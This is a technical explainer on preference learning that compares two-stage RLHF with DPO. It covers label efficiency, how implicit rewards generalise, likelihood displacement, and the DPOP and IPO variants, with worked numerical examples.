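Responses with the same reward have the same total, as they should, but how the policy reaches each total depends on the reference. The reward doesn't depend on the opening, yet the policy raises the probability of opening with A from 0.50 to 0.68 because the reference is more likely to finish well after A.

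With 50,000 possible openings, a reward model would still need only one rule, that right endings are good, but the policy would need a separate adjustment for each opening. A different reference would change the adjustments but not the rule.

These adjustments describe the reference and contain no information about people's preferences. A developer can sample from the reference without collecting labels, but DPO has no separate step for measuring the adjustments, so the network has to learn them while fitting the labelled pairs. Whether this takes more labels depends on how the policy is built.

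### When both methods need the same number of labels

In a simple linear model, the formulations do not differ in how much data they need or how well they generalise. Let $\psi(y)$ be a list of $d$ numerical features of a response $y$. A reward model with weights $\theta$ gives the response a score of $\beta\,\theta^\top\psi(y)$. A policy with the same weights gives it a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(\theta^\top\psi(y))$.

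The policy's implicit reward is then the same weighted sum minus a constant, which cancels in every comparison. Fitting the reward model and running DPO therefore minimise the same function of the same weights. Shi and colleagues conclude that the two need the same number of samples. However, this policy distributes probability over all complete responses at once, whereas a language model distributes it one token at a time.

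*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) also studied linear rewards and policies of this general kind, but derived different rates for the two methods. According to Shi and colleagues, when the reward is realizable and optimisation is exact, the loss from having only $n$ comparisons is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for RLHF and $d/(\beta n)$ for DPO. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, 100,000 comparisons give a loss of 0.32 for RLHF and 1 for DPO, while 10 million give 0.03 and 0.01. On these rates, RLHF does better until $n$ reaches $d/\beta^2$, which is a million comparisons here, and DPO does better beyond that.

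These rates are upper bounds, so a smaller one doesn't prove that the method loses less. If both methods use plain maximum likelihood and optimise the KL-regularised objective exactly, they return the same policy from any dataset in the linear model above. At least some of the difference between the rates must then come from the analysis. Nika and colleagues also measure expected reward without the KL penalty, which neither method maximises, so both have an additional error that more data can't remove.

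### The two-token task

To find a real difference, Shi and colleagues use a policy that normalises its probabilities after each token, as language models do. In their task, a response consists of a first token $a$ and a second token $b$, each with its own $d$ features. The reward is

$$r^*(a,b) = \beta\left[\,w_{\text{sparse}}^\top\psi(a) + \psi_1(a,b)\,\right],$$

where $\psi_1(a,b)$ is the first feature of the second token. Only $k$ of the $d$ weights in $w_{\text{sparse}}$ are different from zero. A reward like this is called sparse, because only a few features of the first token directly affect it.

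Shi and colleagues design the second token's features, $\psi_1(a,b)$, to include $w_{\text{dense}}^\top\psi(a)$, a sum that can involve every feature of the first token. A reward model receives $\psi_1(a,b)$ as an input, so it only has to learn the $k$ sparse weights. But the policy's value for the first token includes an average over what might follow, which brings in the dense weights, so its target for that token is $w_{\text{sparse}} + w_{\text{dense}}$. With four features, for example, sparse weights of $(2, 0, 0, 0)$ and dense weights of $(0.3, -0.5, 0.8, 0.1)$ give the policy a target of $(2.3, -0.5, 0.8, 0.1)$, which is no longer sparse.

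Shi and colleagues measure error by taking the difference between the learned and true reward gaps for each pair in the dataset, squaring it, and averaging. With $n$ pairs, the error is

$$\text{at most of order } \frac{k\log d}{n} \text{ for the reward model,} \qquad \text{at least of order } \frac{d}{n} \text{ for DPO.}$$

With $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 50$, $k\log d$ is about 460, so, ignoring constants, the reward model would need about 1/22 as many labels as DPO to reach the same error.

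The value of $d$ in this example is realistic. A statistical survey by Liu and colleagues lists 4,096 features in LLaMA 7B's representation of a response, 8,192 in LLaMA 70B's and 12,288 in GPT-3's. The value of $k$ may be too low. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) that an effective reward model trained on fixed features can have 4.2% to 7.5% of its weights nonzero. For $d = 10{,}000$, $k$ would then be between 420 and 750, and $k\log d$ between about 3,900 and 6,900. The reward model's advantage would shrink from a factor of 22 to between 1.4 and 2.6, which constants could easily outweigh.

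### How much the separation depends on the set-up

The advantage comes from assuming that the reward model's weights are sparse. The estimator that achieves the $k\log d/n$ rate considers only solutions with at most $k$ non-zero weights. With plain maximum likelihood, both methods would fit the same reward gaps in this task and make the same error, of order $d/n$. Developers normally train reward models without limiting the number of non-zero weights.

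Searching for the best sparse solution is also impractical, because there are about $10^{135}$ ways to choose 50 features out of 10,000. Shi and colleagues therefore give a second result for a practical estimator, which penalises the total size of the weights and so pushes many of them to zero. Its error is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which falls more slowly as data accumulate.

The lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $d = 10{,}000$, that is 100 million pairs. With that many pairs and $k = 50$, the bounds, again ignoring constants, are as follows.

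| Method | Order of the error |
|---|---|
| Reward model, search over sparse solutions | 0.000005 |
| DPO | 0.0001 |
| Reward model, practical sparse estimator | 0.002 |

The practical estimator's guarantee is about 20 times worse than DPO's. The guarantee is better than $d/n$ only below about 217,000 pairs, and in that range the theorem doesn't show that DPO's error must be as large as $d/n$. The theorem therefore proves an advantage only for the impractical search. The practical estimator may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

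Shi and colleagues also compare how far the resulting policies fall short of the best value of the KL-regularised objective. With the search over sparse solutions, RLHF's shortfall is at most of order $\sqrt{kd\log d/n}$, while DPO's is at least of order $d^2/n$ once $n$ is large enough. RLHF's bound falls more slowly as $n$ grows, so the bounds guarantee that RLHF's policy is better only up to about 2 billion pairs in the example. Beyond that, they no longer show which policy is better.

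The comparison is also uneven, because the reward model already includes the dense part through the features of the second token. In the policy, the same term appears in the score of every possible second token and cancels in the normalisation, so it has to come from the first token's weights. The lower bound for DPO is a worst case over all dense parts, as if the dense part were unknown. But a developer could calculate it from the features and the reference, then search for policy weights that differ from it in at most $k$ places. A lemma that Shi and colleagues prove for their reward model covers this kind of search and would seem to give DPO the $k\log d/n$ rate as well.

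Ordinary DPO doesn't do this, so the example identifies a weakness in how people use DPO, but it doesn't show that DPO needs more labels whatever the developer does. The task is also artificial in other ways. The second token repeats the first in every training pair, both methods start with the correct weights for the second token, and the proof doesn't directly extend to responses of three or more tokens. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, object that the result requires nonstandard reward models and an estimation method tailored to one particular reward. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is specific, but argue that the underlying problem is general, because a policy always has to represent values that combine the reward with the reference.

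### A test with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs

Shi and colleagues also tested label efficiency on GPT-2-large, using the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They drew training sets of 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, with labels for which response was better overall or which was safer. For each set, they trained one copy of the model with DPO and another as an explicit reward model, using the same training settings. Every model ranked at least 85% of its training pairs correctly.

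On both kinds of preference, the explicit reward did better than the implicit one as the number of pairs fell. This result, from an ordinary network and real preference data, supports the claim that reward models need fewer labels. But it covers one small model and one dataset, and it doesn't test the sparsity explanation, since the reward model was not limited to a few non-zero weights. With so few examples, how a network generalises from one response to another could matter more than the number of weights to estimate.

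### Why wording affects implicit rewards

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) reported that implicit rewards generalise less well than explicit ones. Razin and colleagues summarise the finding by saying that implicit rewards tend to rank unseen responses less accurately, especially when the test data differ from the training data. Later comparisons, including some by Swamy and colleagues, gave similar results.

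This is puzzling because the two kinds of reward can be almost identical. Both can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. An explicit reward model computes a weighted sum of the numbers the network uses to summarise the response (its hidden representation). An implicit reward uses the probabilities of the response's tokens.

Razin and colleagues explain the gap by working out how a training step on one pair changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$. They simplify the problem by keeping the hidden representations fixed and training only the last layer. For an explicit reward, the change is

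$$\Delta r(\bar y) = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h(\bar y),\; h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big\rangle,$$

where $h$ is the hidden representation, $\eta$ is the size of the training step and $g$ is a positive number that shrinks as the model learns the pair. The angle brackets measure how closely two lists of numbers align. The reward of $\bar y$ rises if its representation aligns better with the preferred response than with the rejected one. Representations of this kind tend to reflect meaning, so a response can benefit even if it shares no words with the preferred one.

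For an implicit reward, the tokens themselves matter. Suppose a prompt has four possible one-word answers, and one training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". Training raises the score of "Yes" before normalisation by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the result is:

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Sure | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.33 |
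| No | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.33 |
| Nope | 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.33 |

"Sure" means the same as "Yes", but its implicit reward has fallen because training moved some of its probability to "Yes". "Nope" lost the same proportion of its probability, so the implicit reward doesn't distinguish "Sure" from "Nope". An explicit reward model would probably rank "Sure" above "Nope" if its hidden representations of "Sure" and "Yes" are similar.

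Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-token responses. If neither token in a test pair appeared as a response in training, the implicit reward gives both the same score, so its accuracy stays at 50% however long training continues. An explicit reward can rank such pairs correctly if the hidden representations separate good responses from bad ones. However, Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li (2025) that, under similar conditions, implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts when the possible responses stay the same.

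Longer responses can fare worse than a tie. The change in the implicit reward is then a sum over pairs of tokens, one from $\bar y$ and one from a training response. Each term is the alignment between the hidden representations at the two positions, multiplied by a coefficient. When the two tokens are the same, the coefficient is positive. When they are different tokens $u$ and $v$, it is

$$\rho = \sum_{s}\pi(s\mid c_u)\,\pi(s\mid c_v) \;-\; \pi(u\mid c_v) \;-\; \pi(v\mid c_u),$$

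where $c_u$ and $c_v$ are the texts before the two tokens and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The subtracted terms are large when each token would be a natural choice in the other's place, which is often true of synonyms. A training step that raises the reward of one phrasing can therefore lower the reward of another phrasing with the same meaning.

### Tests on paraphrases, translations and new subjects

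Razin and colleagues produced this reversal in a controlled experiment. They used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, and wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree. They trained explicit and implicit rewards to prefer agreement, starting from four models with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and this time they trained the whole network. Both ranked the original responses perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit rewards were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time.

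Accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, so training had affected how the implicit rewards ranked the paraphrases, but in the wrong direction. With only eight training responses, though, a network can easily tie its reward to particular words. Real preference data contain many ways of expressing the same judgement, which should make this failure less severe.

To find out, Razin and colleagues trained reward models on two larger datasets, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The first dataset, UltraFeedback, contains general chat. For its reworded tests, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. The tests on new subjects covered maths and code. For the second dataset, RewardMATH, the reworded test was the maths portion of the RewardBench benchmark, and the new subjects were chat and code. The table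 gives average accuracy at picking the preferred response.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subjects | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Reworded | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subjects | 50.5% | 51.7% |

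The RewardMATH results fit the explanation best. Both rewards were almost perfect on held-out problems from the same dataset, but on the maths problems from RewardBench the implicit reward was barely better than guessing. The two datasets may differ in more than wording, but the explicit reward performed well on both.

The chat results are less clear. Explicit rewards were more accurate on both the original and the reworded responses, but rewording lowered their accuracy by 8.7 percentage points and that of implicit rewards by only 4.4. If implicit rewards depend more on wording, their accuracy might be expected to fall more. Razin and colleagues argue that even the ordinary test set partly tests rewording, because it contains new responses that resemble the training data in meaning but not in their exact words. Implicit rewards would then already have lost accuracy on the original responses.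 This is plausible, but it means that the size of the drop can't show whether implicit rewards depend more on wording.

When the subject changed from chat to maths and code, the implicit rewards did almost 10 points better, so they don't always generalise worse. Razin and colleagues don't identify a cause, and leave open whether there are cases where implicit rewards consistently do better. The near tie after training on RewardMATH is weak evidence either way, because both rewards were close to chance on chat and code.

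### Other explanations for the gap

Razin and colleagues also prove that an implicit reward's network can learn to recognise good responses without learning to generate them. They were testing whether having to learn both makes implicit rewards less accurate. An implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the policy's chance of producing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. For a margin of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model gets an answer right once in a trillion attempts, the policy could still need about 45 million attempts to get it right once.

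Razin and colleagues confirmed that an implicit reward can rank responses accurately even when its policy can't generate good ones. They used Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. After training on 1,000 examples with ten points each, implicit rewards scored the valid route higher in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for explicit rewards. The corresponding policies produced no valid routes. This result concerns only the accuracy of the reward. As the researchers note, the difficulty of generating good responses could still explain why policies trained by DPO and RLHF perform differently.

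Two smaller differences between the rewards also failed to explain the gap. An implicit reward uses the hidden representation at every token, while an explicit one normally uses only the one at the last token. The gap remained when Razin and colleagues trained explicit rewards on the representations of all the tokens. An implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability, and the gap remained when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

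Another variant asks the language model whether a response is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. It handled rewording much as explicit rewards did. This suggests that the difficulty comes from basing the reward on the probabilities of the words in the response being judged, rather than from using token probabilities at all.

On UltraFeedback's test set, explicit rewards also separated responses more widely than implicit rewards did, by 1.01 standard deviations of their scores compared with 0.81. Razin and colleagues cite their earlier proofs that small gaps between rewards can slow reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning that uses a DPO policy as its reward model might therefore be slow even on data where the policy ranks responses accurately.

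### Labels and computation

A method that needs fewer labels can still cost more, because generating responses and training networks also take money and time. The experiments by Shi and colleagues and by Razin and colleagues compare reward accuracy after training on the same pairs. A developer who trains an explicit reward model still has to train a policy against it, and doing so with PPO usually takes more computation than DPO.

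Suppose two-stage RLHF needs 4,000 fewer labels than DPO to reach a given quality, but an extra $500 of computation. If people provide the labels at $1 each, RLHF is $3,500 cheaper overall. If an AI judge provides them at one cent each, RLHF saves only $40 on labels, so DPO is $460 cheaper. Label efficiency therefore matters less for cost as a field relies more on AI judges, but it still matters where only experts or particular groups of users can provide the labels.

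Sparse estimation involves a similar trade-off. The estimator with the strongest guarantee uses labels very efficiently but requires an enormous search, while the practical one runs quickly but has a weaker guarantee. An estimate of how many labels a method needs therefore means little without a stated limit on the method's computation.

Developers can also combine the two approaches by using an explicit reward model to label new pairs for DPO. Several projects cited by Razin and colleagues have done this for DPO or similar methods. Labelling pairs this way avoids PPO and could pass on some of the explicit reward's accuracy on reworded responses, along with its mistakes. However, the UltraFeedback results suggest that a reward model trained on general chat could label maths and code pairs less accurately than DPO's implicit reward.

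## How the gradients differ during training

Two-stage RLHF and DPO can take different paths to the same optimum, even when both have enough labels to find it. Developers usually stop training well before the optimum, so the path affects the final policy. This path depends on the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each change to the network's parameters.

### The two gradients side by side

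The second stage of RLHF climbs the KL-regularised objective $J$. For one prompt, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(y)-\hat r_\theta(y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big],$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is the policy's implicit reward, which enters through the KL penalty. Shi and colleagues rewrite this average over single responses as an average over pairs, which makes it easy to compare with DPO. Write $\Delta r$ for the reward of $y$ minus that of $y'$, $\Delta\hat r_\theta$ for the same gap in implicit reward, and $g$ for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y')$, the direction that raises $y$ against $y'$. The two methods then move the parameters along

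$$\text{RLHF:}\quad \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(\Delta r-\Delta\hat r_\theta)\,g\big],$$

$$\text{DPO:}\quad \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\big[\big(\sigma(\Delta r)-\sigma(\Delta\hat r_\theta)\big)\,g\big].$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the pairs in the dataset. The DPO line assumes many Bradley-Terry labels per pair. If a pair has a single label that favours $y$, 1 replaces $\sigma(\Delta r)$.

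Both updates are zero when the implicit gaps equal the true ones, which is why the optimum is the same. Before that point, the updates are computed from different responses. RLHF samples from the current policy, so if training makes a new response common, the reward model soon scores it. Offline DPO trains only on the responses in its dataset.

RLHF and DPO also weight each pair differently. In RLHF the weight is the true reward gap minus the policy's gap $\Delta\hat r_\theta$, however large that difference is. DPO passes both gaps through the logistic function before subtracting, so its weight can't exceed 1 in magnitude. At the start of training, when $\Delta\hat r_\theta=0$, a true gap of 1 gets a weight of 1 in RLHF and 0.23 in DPO, while a true gap of 8 gets 8 in RLHF and 0.50 in DPO. This limits the effect of a few extreme rewards on DPO, but it also makes DPO slow to correct large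 errors. For example, if the true gap is 1 and the policy has overshot to 5, the weight is −4 in RLHF and only −0.26 in DPO.

DPO also constrains the policy less than RLHF does. Its loss on a pair depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so lowering both by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. RLHF also uses differences, but its pairs include every response the policy is likely to generate, so a response that gains probability is soon compared with others.

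### How both probabilities can fall

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the name *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the probability of preferred responses while the preference loss improves. Several groups had noticed it before. It happens in three steps:

1. The log-probability of the preferred response falls by, say, 1 and that of the rejected response by 3. The margin grows by 2, exactly as if the preferred response had risen by 2 and the other had stayed put.
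2. Probabilities add up to one, so what these two responses lose goes to others, which the pair doesn't mention.
3. The network's shared parameters determine which others gain.

When DPO trains a tabular policy on a single pair, it raises the preferred response's score (its value before normalisation) and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, so the preferred response always gains probability. A language model, by contrast, computes every score from the same hidden representation of the text so far, so changing that representation moves all the scores at once.

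Suppose the model describes each possible answer by two numbers, one for how negative it is and one for how ordinary it is. An answer's score multiplies these by the two numbers in the hidden representation and adds the results. Now train the model to prefer "No" to "Never", adjusting only the hidden representation. DPO moves it in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, 1). Moving it by exactly that much gives:

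| Answer | Description | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −1 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 0.05 | 0.77 |

The model now outputs "Yes", even though the loss on the pair (with $\beta=1$) has dropped from 0.69 to 0.13 and a developer watching it would see steady progress. "Never" is more negative than "No", so separating them makes the representation less negative, which raises the probability of "Yes" the most.

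Razin and colleagues found the same thing in real models. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model briefly on the preferred answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised those of "Maybe", "No" and "Never". Because the drop occurred with one prompt and one-token answers, it doesn't require limited model capacity, long responses or large datasets, the causes proposed in earlier explanations.

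Displacement can also be harmless. When the same model learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that became more likely were "yes" and other spellings of the same word.

For longer responses, the theory points to the hidden representations at each token. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of these representations over the preferred and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues define a similarity score, CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity), as

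$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

A higher score means that the network represents the two responses more similarly, and the theory predicts more displacement for such pairs. To test this, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took five groups of 512 pairs from across the ranking, and trained a separate model on each. Preferred responses gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups but lost it in the others, with larger losses in groups with higher scores. Earlier work had suggested ranking pairs by how many edits turn one response into the other, but that ranking barely predicted displacement.

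### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. An AI judge marked which responses were refusals. The researchers always labeled a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal, and used a separate reward model to break ties. Both models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of prompts both responses were refusals.

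DPO made the models less safe. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The usual trade-off between helpfulness and safety doesn't explain the drop, because nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness.

Pairs of two refusals contained little information about when to refuse. If both refusals are equally good, the shared optimum leaves their relative odds unchanged, but DPO still separates them when one has to be labeled as better. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, which suggests that the quality of the tie-breaking labels mattered little. Refusal rates also dropped when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals or only on pairs of two non-refusals.

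Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusals fell again beyond that. This meant discarding at least 85% of the data, although much of it was uninformative. The experiment shows convincingly that DPO can reverse the behaviour it is meant to teach, but the setting made this failure unusually likely. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general chat, so displacement there may be mostly harmless.

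### Learning dynamics and the squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) offer a more general account of where the probability goes. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates it, one training step on a prompt $x$ changes the log-probabilities at another prompt $x'$ by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x') \approx -\,\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The term $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores at $x$, so it determines which scores the step pushes and how hard. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly a push at $x$ carries over to $x'$ through shared parameters. $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for normalisation, since raising one probability must lower others. The equation applies directly to a single token. In a longer response, $x$ and $x'$ can stand for two different stretches of text, each with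 a next token to predict.

Lowering the probability of a rejected response can also lower the probability of responses that nobody rejected. Suppose four possible next words have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and an update lowers the log-probability of the rarest. The gradient reduces that word's score by almost the full step and raises each other word's score in proportion to that word's probability. With a step of size 1, the probabilities become 0.957, 0.028, 0.013 and 0.002. The most likely word gains probability, while the two middle words lose more than half of theirs. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses this *squeezing effect* with the same framework.

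In DPO, the effect appears after the first token where the two responses differ. At that token, both responses have the same preceding text, so the upward push on one token cancels the side effect of the downward push on the other. After that, the preceding text differs between the responses, so only the downward push acts on the rejected response. At each position, this push raises the probability of the token that was already most likely. If the network represents the preferred response similarly, the change also affects that response through $\mathcal{K}$.

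DPO's weight $\sigma(-\Delta\hat r_\theta)$ shrinks once the policy has separated the pair, which should limit the squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, argues that the weight often doesn't shrink enough, so squeezing still occurs when the rejected response is an "easy negative", one that already has low probability under the model. If so, a dataset full of obviously bad rejected responses isn't safe either, even though its pairs would pass a check that the two responses aren't too similar.

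### DPOP and its costs

One repair is DPO-Positive, or DPOP, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred response is less likely than under the reference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\Delta\hat r_\theta-\beta\lambda\,\max\!\Big(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)}\Big)\right).$$

When the preferred response is more probable than it was under the reference model, DPOP has the same gradient as ordinary DPO. When it is less probable, the upward push on the preferred response becomes $1+\lambda$ times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) reports that Pal and colleagues set $\lambda$ to between 5 and 500.

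In the "No" and "Never" example, $\lambda=5$ changes the direction of the update to six times "No" minus "Never", or (9, 6). This lowers the score of "Yes" by 12 and raises "No" by 24, but it also raises "Never" by 27. The two answers are so similar that raising the score of one also raises the other, and the model loses some of the margin it had learned.

DPOP can also pull the policy away from the optimum that DPO shares with RLHF, because reaching that optimum sometimes requires lowering the probability of a preferred response. In the earlier example with rewards of 2, 3 and 1 for A, B and C, judges prefer A to C, but the optimal policy lowers A's probability from 0.33 to 0.245 because B is better than both. At that optimum, with $\lambda=5$ and $\beta=1$, the DPOP penalty on the comparison of A with C is 1.54, which is more than the true reward gap of 1, so the loss would push A's probability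 back up.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that DPOP's penalty becomes substantial only when the preferred response's probability approaches zero. DPOP can also reach its minimum by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, so rejected responses continue to dominate training and probability can still shift to responses unlike those in the data. A simpler alternative adds a term to the loss that directly raises the likelihood of preferred responses. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that this term prevented refusals from falling but increased them less than filtering the data did.

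Other repairs act on the responses that receive the displaced probability. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) keeps the pairwise loss and adds a penalty on the response that the reference model produces by always picking its most likely next token. Its method is also called DPOP, but has little in common with the other method of that name. The penalty may help if the displaced probability goes to that response, but it doesn't cover the many others that could receive it.

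### One hard label and an unbounded margin

A pair with a single label gives a tabular policy no finite optimum, because DPO's weight on the pair, $\sigma(-m)$ for an implicit reward margin of $m$, shrinks but never reaches zero. If the policy starts at the reference and takes small steps, the margin after training time $t$ satisfies

$$m+e^{m}=1+2\beta^2t.$$

If a margin of 1 takes 100 updates, a margin of 2 takes about 310, a margin of 4 about 2,100 and a margin of 8 about 110,000. The margin grows more and more slowly, but without limit. Even a small margin can mean a large change in the odds between the two responses. With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 4 means the odds have changed by a factor of $e^{40}$, about $10^{17}$.

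With enough labels, DPO multiplies the reference's odds by the exponential of $\log\!\big(p/(1-p)\big)/\beta$, where $p$ is the true preference probability. If $p=0.73$, the exponent is 10 for $\beta=0.1$ and 1 for $\beta=1$. If $p=0.99$, it is 46 for $\beta=0.1$ and 4.6 for $\beta=1$. In both cases, the larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. But if every label agrees, $p$ appears to be 1 and the exponent is infinite however large $\beta$ is, so the KL penalty in DPO's derivation no longer limits how far the policy moves from the reference.

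*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) mainly criticises DPO for overfitting. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarises the argument, this happens when preferences are deterministic or nearly so, and it comes at the expense of the KL term. DPO overfits because it converts probabilities to rewards through log-odds, which turns a small change in probability near certainty into a huge change in reward.

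### IPO's squared loss

Azar and colleagues start from a more general objective. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function, $\mu$ is the policy that supplied the data and $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. If $\Psi$ converts a probability to log-odds and preferences follow Bradley-Terry, this is the usual RLHF objective. Identity preference optimization, or IPO, leaves the probability as it is.

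The reward of a response is then its average win rate against $\mu$, written $w(y)$, which always lies between 0 and 1. The optimum has the familiar form, as *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out, with $\pi^*(y)$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(w(y)/\tau)$. Let $a(y)$ be $\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ and let $h=a(y)-a(y')$. At the optimum, every pair satisfies

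$$h=\frac{w(y)-w(y')}{\tau}.$$

A natural way to find the policy is to minimise the average squared difference between the two sides over pairs drawn from $\mu$. The win rates are unknown, but a single label can replace their difference. Let $I$ be 1 if the judge prefers $y$ and 0 otherwise. In the expanded square, the policy and the win rates appear together only in the average of $h\,(w(y)-w(y'))$, which equals $2\,\mathbb{E}[a(y)w(y)]-\mathbb{E}[a(y)]$ because the average win rate is one half. The average of $hI$ has the same value, so minimising the average of $(h-I/\tau)^2$ gives the same policy.

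Each pair can appear in either order. In one order the label is 1 and the loss is $(h-1/\tau)^2$, where $h$ now compares the preferred response with the rejected one. In the other the label is 0 and the loss is $h^2$. Averaging them and completing the square leaves, apart from a constant,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}.$$

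The margin now has a finite target even with one label. With $\tau=0.1$, the target is 5, which changes the odds by a factor of about 148. The gradient is zero at the target and reverses beyond it, which brings the margin back down. With many labels on one pair, the target becomes $(p-\tfrac12)/\tau$, which is 2.3 for $p=0.73$ and at most 5, when all the labels agree.

The tradeoff is that IPO has a different optimum. It maximises the win rate against the policy that produced the data, so changing that policy changes the rewards even when preferences fit Bradley-Terry perfectly. IPO's fixed margin may also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference policy's log-odds of the preferred response against the rejected one are below $-1/(2\tau)$, a policy with zero IPO loss still assigns the rejected response a higher probability.

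IPO doesn't prevent likelihood displacement either. Its loss also depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it limits how far they can move apart but not how far both can fall. Razin and colleagues repeated several of their experiments with IPO and got similar results.

### Why a constant can change a policy-gradient step

Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change the comparisons between responses, the DPO gradient or the optimal policy. It doesn't change the exact policy gradient either, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses. But the constant does change the gradient estimate used in real training, which comes from a few samples because there are too many possible responses to average over.

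Suppose a policy gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, and increasing it makes A more likely and B less likely. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to this parameter is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Training starts at the reference policy, so the KL penalty contributes nothing yet. The table shows the parameter update from one sampled response.

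| Rewards for A and B | Step if A is drawn | Step if B is drawn | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 11 and 10 | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 |
| −9 and −10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

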